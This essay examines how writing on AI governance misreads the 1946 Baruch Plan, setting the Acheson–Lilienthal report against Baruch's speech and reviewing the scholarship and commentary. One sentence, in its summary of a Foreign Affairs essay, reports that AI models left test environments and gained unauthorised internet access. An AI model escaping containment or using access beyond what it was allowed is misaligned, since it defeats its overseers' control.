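# Common misreadings of the Baruch Plan in writing on AI governance

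## The 1946 proposals to put atomic energy under international control

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to place atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international body would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and once that system was running, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days later. Talks continued until 1949 without producing a treaty, and both countries went on to build large nuclear arsenals. Writing on AI governance now often cites the episode, sometimes as a model to copy and sometimes as evidence that rival powers will never accept such a plan.

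People at the time called the subject the "international control of atomic energy". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) takes the phrase to cover weapons as well as the science, technology and materials behind them, whether the rules came through a treaty among states or an international organisation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
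| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a UN commission on atomic energy |
| 27 December 1945 | After a conference in Moscow, the Soviet Union joins the call |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
| 28 March 1946 | The US State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the study behind the American plan |
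| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| 19 June 1946 | The Soviet Union proposes a treaty to ban atomic weapons |
| End of December 1946 | The UNAEC approves a report along American lines; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| May 1948 | The UNAEC reports that it has reached an impasse |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1949 | The General Assembly suspends the UNAEC's work |

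### Why governments discussed control

The atomic bombs of August 1945 came from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that General Leslie Groves ran for the US Army, with Britain as a junior partner. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. For the next four years, no country except the United States had an atomic bomb.

Officials in Washington did not expect the atomic monopoly to last. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected a worldwide arms race to bring bigger bombs and thought only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attack could provide security.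 President Harry Truman made some of these points publicly in October 1945. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, his principles included that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long and that no adequate military defence against them was in sight.

On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, made the same two points in a joint declaration, which a minister read to the House of Commons that day (UK Parliament, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. They withheld detailed industrial know-how, because most of it would serve equally well for weapons, until someone could devise effective, enforceable safeguards. A UN commission was to work out these safeguards. They also conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation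 bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

The United States also faced pressure to keep the bomb. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, while Soviet troops remained in Eastern Europe, and Wu notes that many Americans thought the bomb gave them enough military strength. But the stockpile was small, at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

Proposals for international control began during the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant suggested a free flow of scientific information under international inspection. In November 1945 Bush drew up a plan in stages that ended with the United States giving up its bombs. A State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky reworked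 the plan for the Moscow conference in December so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

### Uranium, isotopes, reactors and plutonium

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by American experts, called uranium, a heavy metal found in ore, indispensable for making either explosives or power on a large scale (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Thorium, another metal, could also serve as a raw material, but the experts did not think it could replace uranium.

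Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and less than 1 per cent uranium-235. The rarer isotope splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom gives off particles that split further atoms. A uranium bomb needs a very high share of uranium-235. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, so the Manhattan Project had to build enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated them using their slight difference in weight. The Hiroshima bomb contained uranium from Oak Ridge.

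A reactor sustains a steady chain reaction, producing heat that a power station can use to make electricity. Some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and can also be used in bombs, as it was at Nagasaki. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can extract the plutonium from used fuel. This is hard and dangerous work, but it does not require a plant for separating isotopes. A country that can build a reactor for power can therefore build one for plutonium, as Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Because of this overlap, the planners of 1946 thought that simply banning bombs would leave most of the problem unsolved. They therefore spoke of "dangerous activities", meaning all atomic work that could lead to weapons, whatever its declared purpose.

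### The UN commission and the veto

James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, took the idea of a UN commission to Moscow in December 1945, where he met the British and Soviet foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they then surprised Byrnes by accepting the American proposal with one change: the General Assembly would set up the commission, but the commission would answer to the Security Council.

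The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) record the argument over this change on 23 December. Molotov held that security was the most important side of atomic energy and that the UN Charter made the Council responsible for security. Byrnes was willing to have the commission report to the Council but not work under its direction, because someone might then argue that the commission could do nothing without positive orders. Bevin worried that the public would think the ministers had forgotten the industrial uses, and he offered a compromise under which the Council could instruct the commission on matters affecting security. The ministers settled on something close to that, adding a clause that made the commission accountable to the Council on those matters.

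The procedural wording reflected a difference in voting rules between the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council then had eleven members. Five were permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and the other six, including Poland in 1946, served limited terms. The Charter required all five permanent members to agree on anything beyond procedure, so any one of them could veto a decision even if the other ten members were in favour. The General Assembly had no veto and decided by majority, and as the Department of Energy observes, most of its members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

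The Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, in the first resolution it ever adopted, by 47 votes to none. Under the terms of the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the UNAEC had one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus Canada whenever Canada was not on the Council, which made twelve members in 1946. The Assembly asked it for proposals on four subjects:

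- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to the extent necessary to keep its use peaceful
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that did not

The work was to go forward in separate stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began.

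The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) could only make recommendations. It reported to the Security Council, where permanent members had a veto, and a control treaty would then have needed ratification by governments. No member had a veto in the UNAEC, which approved its second report in September 1947 although the Soviet Union voted against it.

### From the American report to the vote

While the UN was setting up its commission, the US government still had to decide what to propose to it. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Acheson wanted technical advice, so the committee appointed a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity, chaired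 the board. Oppenheimer sat on it with three men from industry: Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company; Harry Winne, an engineer at General Electric; and Charles Thomas, a chemist.

The five first met on 23 January and worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, consulted scientists, industrial experts and geologists, and largely followed Oppenheimer's lead. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), was dated 16 March and soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Its central proposal was an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself own and operate the dangerous activities. The board described its work as a place to begin. The State Department (1946) published the report on 28 March.

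Relations between the wartime allies were worsening while the board was writing its report. In February and March, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

Truman asked Baruch on 17 March to represent the United States on the UNAEC. Baruch was seventy-five, rich, famous and popular with Congress, which was then fighting over atomic secrets. Wu reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had stated in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch disliked the publication of the report because he feared it would reduce him to a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. He asked Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board to stay on as his advisers, but they declined,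 partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. After some months of bargaining within the government, he adopted most of their plan and added to it, above all a demand that no permanent member be able to veto the punishment of violators.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June at the UNAEC's opening session. He began his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives at length, by describing the delegates' task as "a choice between the quick and the dead". On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister and representative on the Security Council, replied with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and arrange supervision afterwards. In July Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that the Soviet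 Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part.

American officials also disagreed among themselves. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, criticised Baruch's terms, and Truman dismissed him in September after a public quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union. By then Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade sharing information with other countries about the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

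When the political talks stalled, the UNAEC turned to its Scientific and Technical Committee, which considered only whether control was technically possible. In October the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think it impossible. The Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because nearly all the information behind them came from the United States. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, informed Moscow that a resolution of 13 November had set 31 December as the date for reporting to the Security Council. At the end of December ten of the twelve members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch and his staff then resigned, saying that the regular American representative at the UN should speak in the Council.

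The Council debated the report until March 1947 and sent the matter back to the UNAEC. The UNAEC issued a second report in September. In its third, in May 1948, it declared an impasse and asked to suspend its negotiations. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly insisted on more talks, which were still going on when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, to the surprise of most American intelligence and military planners. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's figures. In November the Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work.

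## Who cites the Baruch Plan in writing on AI, and for what

People who write about governing AI use the talks of 1946 to 1949 for four main purposes:

- as a model to revive, usually by proposing an international authority over the most dangerous AI work
- as a warning about how to negotiate, for instance against terms that a rival will read as a bid to stay ahead
- as evidence that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy
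- as evidence that rival powers will not agree to control

Nobody appears to have counted how often writers on AI cite the plan or get its history wrong. The texts compared here come mostly from a 2025 literature review and from news searches covering September and October 2026. They are not a random sample, so "common" here means only that an error recurs among them.

### The plan among other nuclear precedents

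People compare AI with several episodes from nuclear history, including the Baruch Plan, a precedent for handing a technology over to an international body, and the Manhattan Project, a precedent for racing to build one. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons observes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and more than fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. Many of her examples concern winning a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

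Leading figures in the industry use the comparison too. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* (2026), a Russian version of an essay from the American journal of that name, lists several. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff. When people ask OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, how to regulate AI, he often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The IAEA dates from 1957 and has far weaker powers than the authority the Americans proposed in 1946, so a call for "an IAEA for AI" is a call for much less than a Baruch Plan.

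Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for papers and reports in English. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then checked titles, abstracts and introductions. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and she found more in reference lists. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation about AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. None of her example search terms names the Baruch Plan, so the 43 works show how scholars use nuclear history in general.

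Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development and governance.** These works study the uncertain years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, including the first attempts at control.
- **International security and strategy.** Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They suggest that rival powers might hold back from a bid for AI dominance if each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.
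- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of this work asks whether AI needs a body like the IAEA, and how anyone could verify an agreement about software.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here researchers look to the rules for nuclear power stations, including safety standards, liability and the reporting of accidents.

The plan belongs mainly to the first area, though much of the research there is about other subjects. Among the five works Hatz names at the head of that group, Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and Ord (2022) studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Hatz also notes that earlier works tended to look at the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries have renounced nuclear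 weapons.

On the plan itself, Hatz finds that researchers "tend to draw cautionary lessons" from its failure. The paragraph supporting this finding cites only two works, the study by Zaidi and Dafoe and one by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025). Quoting the finding as the view of all 43 works would be a mistake, as most of them deal with other matters.

Hatz also defends this kind of borrowing against a familiar objection. Critics point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies build it, and that software is hard to detect, whereas nuclear weapons are physical objects held by states. Hatz replies that researchers rarely need a close match. Some borrow a vocabulary for describing rivalry, some look for policies to avoid, and others want permission to discuss bold ideas. This is a fair reply, but it makes the history matter more, because a writer who is wrong about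 why the plan failed will draw the wrong warning from it, however alike the two technologies are.

### The study behind most accounts of the talks

Writers on AI rely heavily on one study of the talks, by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Hatz cites it for nearly every statement about the proposals of 1944 to 1951. Zaidi and Dafoe published it in March 2021 as a working paper of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. They wanted to know how people in power behave when they face a technology they believe could destroy civilisation. They chose the atomic bomb because officials and the public recognised its importance at once and argued openly about what to do. They considered an earlier attempt to put aviation under international control the next best case.

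Zaidi and Dafoe's study concentrates on the years from about 1943 to 1951. It draws mostly on books and articles by other historians, with some original documents. They found Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (second edition, 1988) the most detailed and reliable source. They also used newer work on the Soviet side, but much of what AI writers know about 1946 is third-hand.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons:

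1. In the right circumstances, a proposal that would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy.
2. People on the same side of the debate will have different reasons for supporting or opposing control.
3. Control may need the support of "realists", people who see international relations in terms of power and national interest.
4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
5. The public will probably have a strong influence on it.
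6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Governments muddle through, with short-term aims and poor information, and domestic politics pushes them about.
8. Agreement on a workable scheme is hard to reach.
9. A country that tries to cooperate risks strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses.

Most of these lessons concern how a country, nearly always the United States, arrives at a position. Only the last two deal mainly with what happens between countries. Zaidi and Dafoe say they concentrated on the American side because historians have written relatively little about the Soviet one, so anyone who cites them on what Moscow wanted is relying on their thinnest evidence.

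They also warn against relying on a single case. One large shock could have changed how the talks ended, so they advise against treating the outcome as the main evidence. They prefer to study the many decisions along the way, which show how officials received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. This advice counts against the common practice of mentioning that the plan failed and moving on to a conclusion about AI.

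Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from the technology of the 1940s. Private companies lead its development, its accident risks are harder to picture, and a country's progress is harder to verify from outside. A state that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, while more capable AI may keep bringing an advantage. Those differences would make AI harder to control, but others would make it easier. The Soviet Union and the United States had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were by then less starkly opposed.

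The study also has a few errors. For example, its overview places the December 1946 vote in the Security Council, but it took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

### What each argument takes from 1946

Those who want to revive the plan are mainly interested in its central institution, an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous work. One advocacy group calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. But the version that scholars revive may be the earlier American report, without Baruch's changes. Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) take their concept of international control from this earlier document, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They concede that such control would cut deeply into national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may demand something on that scale. They also put forward a milder scheme, "NPT+", in which a limited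 number of states would have advanced AI, under agreed norms for its use, and would share the benefits with the rest.

The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* (2026) goes back further, to an editorial in the same magazine a few days after Hiroshima. Freda Kirchwey, then its editor, believed that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless a powerful international body took charge of the bomb. The article argues that little in the past eighty years has weakened her case. That is debatable, since governments never created such a body and no nuclear war has followed. But the essay that Minval Politika translated into Russian gives reasons not to take much comfort from this, such as the Soviet submarine that came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American naval forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Eighty-one years without nuclear war could owe a good deal to luck,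 and if so, they do not settle whether Kirchwey was right.

The claim that a radical proposal can become official policy has firmer support, because the United States did put such a proposal to the UN, whatever the reasons for its failure. Zaidi and Dafoe identify two conditions that helped: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In 1946 many people expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in any future major war. They had just lived through a terrible war and were ready for drastic measures. The United States was already helping to set up new international organisations, and the scientists who had worked on the bomb used the prestige it had brought them to campaign for control.

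It is uncertain how far those conditions hold for AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, as summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, argues that AI has not yet had a moment comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI companies have recently disclosed that their models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. But it argues that these incidents are unlikely to create lasting political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. A government can also adopt a proposal without much faith in it. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The precedent shows that an idea of this kind can reach international negotiations, but some advocates want it to show more.

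Boudreaux and colleagues use the plan as a warning about negotiation. By Hatz's account, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and they infer that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in holding back together.

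Rob Maness, a former nuclear war planner who later ran for the US Senate, draws nearly the reverse conclusion. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), he writes that the plan died because the first mover "would not surrender superiority on a promise". He takes this as a warning not to ask America to freeze its most advanced AI work while China expands. But Baruch did not ask the United States to stop first. The Soviet counterproposal came closer to what Maness fears, since it put disarmament before supervision. His practical advice does not depend on this history. He favours negotiated limits on the most dangerous military uses of AI, such as letting a machine authorise a strategic attack, provided that each side can verify them.

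Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) uses the plan more pessimistically. It correctly distinguishes the Acheson–Lilienthal report from the revised version that went to the UN. Like Boudreaux and colleagues, it attributes the Soviet rejection to suspicion of American motives, and it compares this to China's response to recent calls for an AI slowdown. It calls international cooperation a "highly unlikely solution" to today's safety concerns, but notes that the IAEA followed in 1957 and that the NPT came into force in 1970, after a series of incidents and near misses. By those dates, cooperation took eleven years to begin after the plan and twenty-four to produce a major treaty. That delay is a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI needs control within a few years, but it does not show that rivals can never agree.

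Sceptics can also find evidence in what happened after 1946. The essay in Minval Politika argues that superpower pressure often did more than international institutions to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea withstood such pressure and built the bomb. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks. Neither argument implies that the Baruch Plan was bound to fail.

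The texts differ greatly in how much space they give to the history:

| Text | Date | Purpose in citing 1946 | Historical passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidi and Dafoe | March 2021 | To draw lessons for governing powerful technologies | The whole study, about 50 pages |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 2024 | To revive the idea of international control | Hatz cites one page |
| Boudreaux and colleagues | 2025 | To warn against terms that lock in one country's lead | Hatz cites two pages on the Soviet rejection |
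| Hatz | August 2025 | To review how scholars use nuclear history | Three main paragraphs and scattered mentions |
| Townhall | September 2026 | To oppose a one-sided American freeze | One sentence |
| Homeland Security News Wire | September 2026 | To argue that cooperation on AI is unlikely | Three short paragraphs |

Short accounts tend to give a single cause for the plan's failure, and they disagree about which. Maness blames American unwillingness to give up a lead, while Homeland Security News Wire blames Soviet suspicion. Hatz, drawing on Zaidi and Dafoe, gives four causes in one sentence: the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A writer who picks only one of these can use the plan to support almost any advice about AI.

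## The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan were different proposals

Writers on AI often treat the two American documents of 1946 as a single scheme. Baruch took most of his plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, including its central idea, an Atomic Development Authority (ADA) to run the dangerous activities. But he added penalties and a demand about the veto, and he was vaguer than the report about who would own the mines. Someone who merges the documents may reject international ownership because of terms that Baruch added. Others make the opposite mistake and blame Baruch for terms he took from the report, such as letting the United States keep making bombs for some time after an agreement.

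### Why the consultants thought inspection would fail

Lilienthal's board of consultants began with the remedy most people had in mind in early 1946, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and a corps of inspectors to enforce it. After studying the idea in some detail, the board agreed unanimously that it offered no prospect of security so long as governments could run their own uranium mines, reactors and separation plants. Work on power and work on bombs overlapped so much that an inspector at a national reactor would have to find out both what its owners were doing and what they intended to do with the plutonium.

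Inspectors would have to watch every step from ore to weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plants. The board doubted that an agency that only inspected could keep up with the science, since its staff might not recognise a factory that worked on a principle new to them.

The board gave even more weight to the human difficulties. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also doubted that capable engineers would want a job that consisted of looking for evidence of cheating, and thought the work might appeal to the sort of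 man who had once joined the squads enforcing Prohibition.

National rivalry underlay these problems. A government that had signed the treaty in good faith would still have a reason to start secret work if it suspected its neighbour of cheating. Inspections would also cause friction, because every visit would imply that the host country might be lying. Sooner or later, officials somewhere would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of doing so.

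The board still called inspection a vital part of any system, and it looked for other measures that would reduce the amount needed. The report is therefore poor support for a claim that verification is useless.

### One owner for the dangerous activities

The board's solution was to give the ADA the sole legal right to mine uranium and to build reactors that made plutonium. Anyone else who did either would be breaking the law, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would no longer have to prove hostile intent, and other governments would get an early, unambiguous warning.

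An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. The board's list had four entries:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235
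- running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it
- research and development on atomic explosives

Only the ADA could carry out these activities. Countries and private firms could do the rest, with licences where necessary. They could process radioactive tracers for medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power. Their reactors would use fuel leased from the ADA, which would first "denature" it. The board hoped this would make the fuel unsuitable for bombs, but it was wrong. Dangerous reactors had to produce the fuel for these safer power reactors, so the board estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the ADA's own plants. The ADA would also have to keep revising which activities counted as dangerous as the science advanced.

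The board had practical reasons for wanting the ADA to build reactors and do research as well as police other people's work. Interesting work would attract good staff, who would notice when something was wrong. The board even assigned the ADA research on atomic explosives, because an agency that knew nothing about new kinds of bomb might not realise that someone was preparing to build one.

The board conceded that camouflage or a remote location might hide a particular plant, but it believed the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too large to conceal. If the ADA suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let ADA staff in. The board offered this only as an idea worth exploring and did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

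### Where the plants would stand

In 1946 the large American plants were at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. The board acknowledged that other countries' only protection against an American atomic attack was American good intentions or secret projects of their own. It therefore wanted the ADA to build similar plants elsewhere and to spread its stockpiles among several countries. The charter, the treaty that would set up the ADA, would probably have to include a plan for where to put the plants and stockpiles, so that no country gained a large advantage.

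The ADA could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, and the board thought a UN guard would be little more than a gesture. The board relied instead on other countries to respond. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions before it had any new bombs, and its rivals could then take over the plants on their own territory. To give more warning, the ADA would choose designs that were hard to misuse and keep its stocks of bomb-ready material as small as practical.

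This arrangement carried a risk for the United States, because if the ADA collapsed, several countries would be left with plants they might not otherwise have had. That risk is also a reason to doubt that the plan was meant to make American dominance permanent. Barnard and colleagues expected nearly all the American advantages to be gone by the time the system was in full operation. The difficulty was that the United States would still have most of them in the years before that.

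### What Baruch kept and what he changed

Baruch's speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces, contained fourteen numbered measures. Several closely follow the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and he offered the delegates copies of it. The table compares his terms with those in the report.

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and raw materials | The ADA owns or leases all useful uranium and thorium deposits and does the mining and refining | The ADA surveys the deposits and brings them "under its dominion"; the form of control depends on the deposit |
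| Production of bomb material | The ADA owns and runs the plants | The ADA manages the plants and owns what they produce |
| Research | Only the ADA works on explosives; other research is open | The same |
| Licensing | The ADA licenses safe reactors and leases them denatured fuel | Much the same, with a warning that the public overrates denaturing |
| Punishment | No scale of penalties; other countries respond to a warning, alone or together | The treaty sets penalties for five kinds of offence |
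| Veto | No proposal to change it | No veto to protect violators |
| Stages | Raw materials first; countries negotiate most of the remaining schedule | The charter sets the stages or the means of moving between them; control of raw materials comes early |
| Existing bombs | No country owns any once the plan is in full operation; no date | Countries dispose of them under the treaty once controls and penalties are in effect; no date |

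The largest difference between the two proposals is punishment. Baruch wanted penalties for possessing or using an atomic bomb, for possessing or separating material suitable for one, for seizing property of the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), for wilfully interfering with the ADA, and for running dangerous projects without its licence. He also suggested that individuals could be held responsible for such crimes, as Nazi leaders were then being held responsible for theirs at Nuremberg.

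Baruch gave two main reasons for including punishment. First, earlier attempts simply to renounce a weapon had failed, and he thought the public would have no faith in another. Second, a country that seized an Atomic Development Authority plant might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Lilienthal's board had also recognised the danger of seizure, but it relied on warning and on the balance of plants between countries. Baruch wanted punishment to be quick and certain, so he asked that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

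Later accounts sometimes describe Baruch's terms as harsher than they were. Williams (2005) says in *The Quick and the Dead*, a short history for the Carnegie Endowment, that Baruch went much further than the report by adding "automatic punishment". He did go further, but he asked for penalties as immediate and certain "as possible" and left their severity to the nations. Zaidi and Dafoe say his punishments included the possibility of atomic attack. Baruch did not mention atomic attack in the speech, although his wording did not exclude it.

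Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest three possible motives that Baruch would have been less likely to announce. He may have wanted to appear as the plan's author, to reduce the risk to the United States if the scheme failed or the Soviet Union broke its word, and to protect the independence of private business. They also mention another historian's view that he designed the whole plan as propaganda.

One passage of the speech could have worried a Soviet listener for a different reason. Baruch said that before a country gave up any "winning weapons" it would need a guarantee of safety against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. None of his fourteen measures made this a condition of American disarmament, but a listener could reasonably have asked whether he might add that condition later.

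### Did Baruch hand the mines to private industry?

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch reduced the role of the ADA and "shifted responsibility for mining and refining of fissionable materials to private industry". Baruch proposed no such transfer in his speech. He wanted the ADA to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control as one of its first tasks, and he called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan". Plans for mining, refining and distribution would follow once the deposits had been located.

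A weaker version of the claim has some basis, because Baruch left room for private companies to mine and refine ore under international control. The board wanted the ADA to do all the mining and refining itself. Baruch said only that the pattern of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. Once the ADA had the control it needed, he wanted it to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. He also proposed that the ADA take over management of a plant handling uranium or thorium when the plant reached "the potential of dangerous use", which might have left some mines and refineries in other hands.

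Zaidi and Dafoe support their reading by noting that Baruch's ADA would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security". But the board had set much the same limit. It listed mining and refining among the dangerous activities, whereas Baruch gave no list.

Williams makes the reverse error. He writes that the authority Baruch proposed would own and control all uranium mining and processing. That is accurate for the board's proposal but too definite for Baruch's speech, in which he spoke of "managerial control or ownership". The difference would have mattered a great deal to a mining company. Williams also credits Baruch with working out that a ban on national plants would make violations easy to identify, but the consultants had made that argument three months earlier.

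The distinction is useful to people who treat advanced computer chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Letting private chip makers continue under international supervision would have a partial precedent in Baruch's speech, while having an international body own the factories would be closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### What each side would give up, and when

Neither document had a timetable, but both had an order of events. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the letter that he and his committee sent with the board's study, listed four points at which the United States would disclose information:

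1. During the negotiations, it would share what other governments needed to judge whether the scheme could work.
2. When the ADA came into existence, it would provide most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the ADA was ready to run production plants, it would provide the industrial know-how.
4. In the last stage, when the ADA took up research on explosives, it would reveal how to build the bomb.

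The committee thought the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, and it expected the saving to be negligible for a longer programme.

The first disclosure was also a smaller concession than it sounds. Late in 1945, seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the Manhattan Project's major laboratories, had sorted the project's secrets into three classes: one to publish immediately, one to publish eventually, and one to keep secret unless there was effective international control. According to Barnard and colleagues, the negotiators needed about a third of the second class, and everything else they needed was already public or in the first. The United States would therefore have begun by disclosing information that its own scientists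 wanted to publish sooner or later, even without a treaty.

The ADA would take physical control in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. The board insisted on the first step because a country with a secret supply of ore could fuel secret plants despite controls elsewhere. Every member, including the United States, would have to tell the ADA what it knew about raw materials and admit ADA geologists. The board also suggested that the ADA might soon need to start keeping accounts of the American production plants, which could keep running in the meantime.

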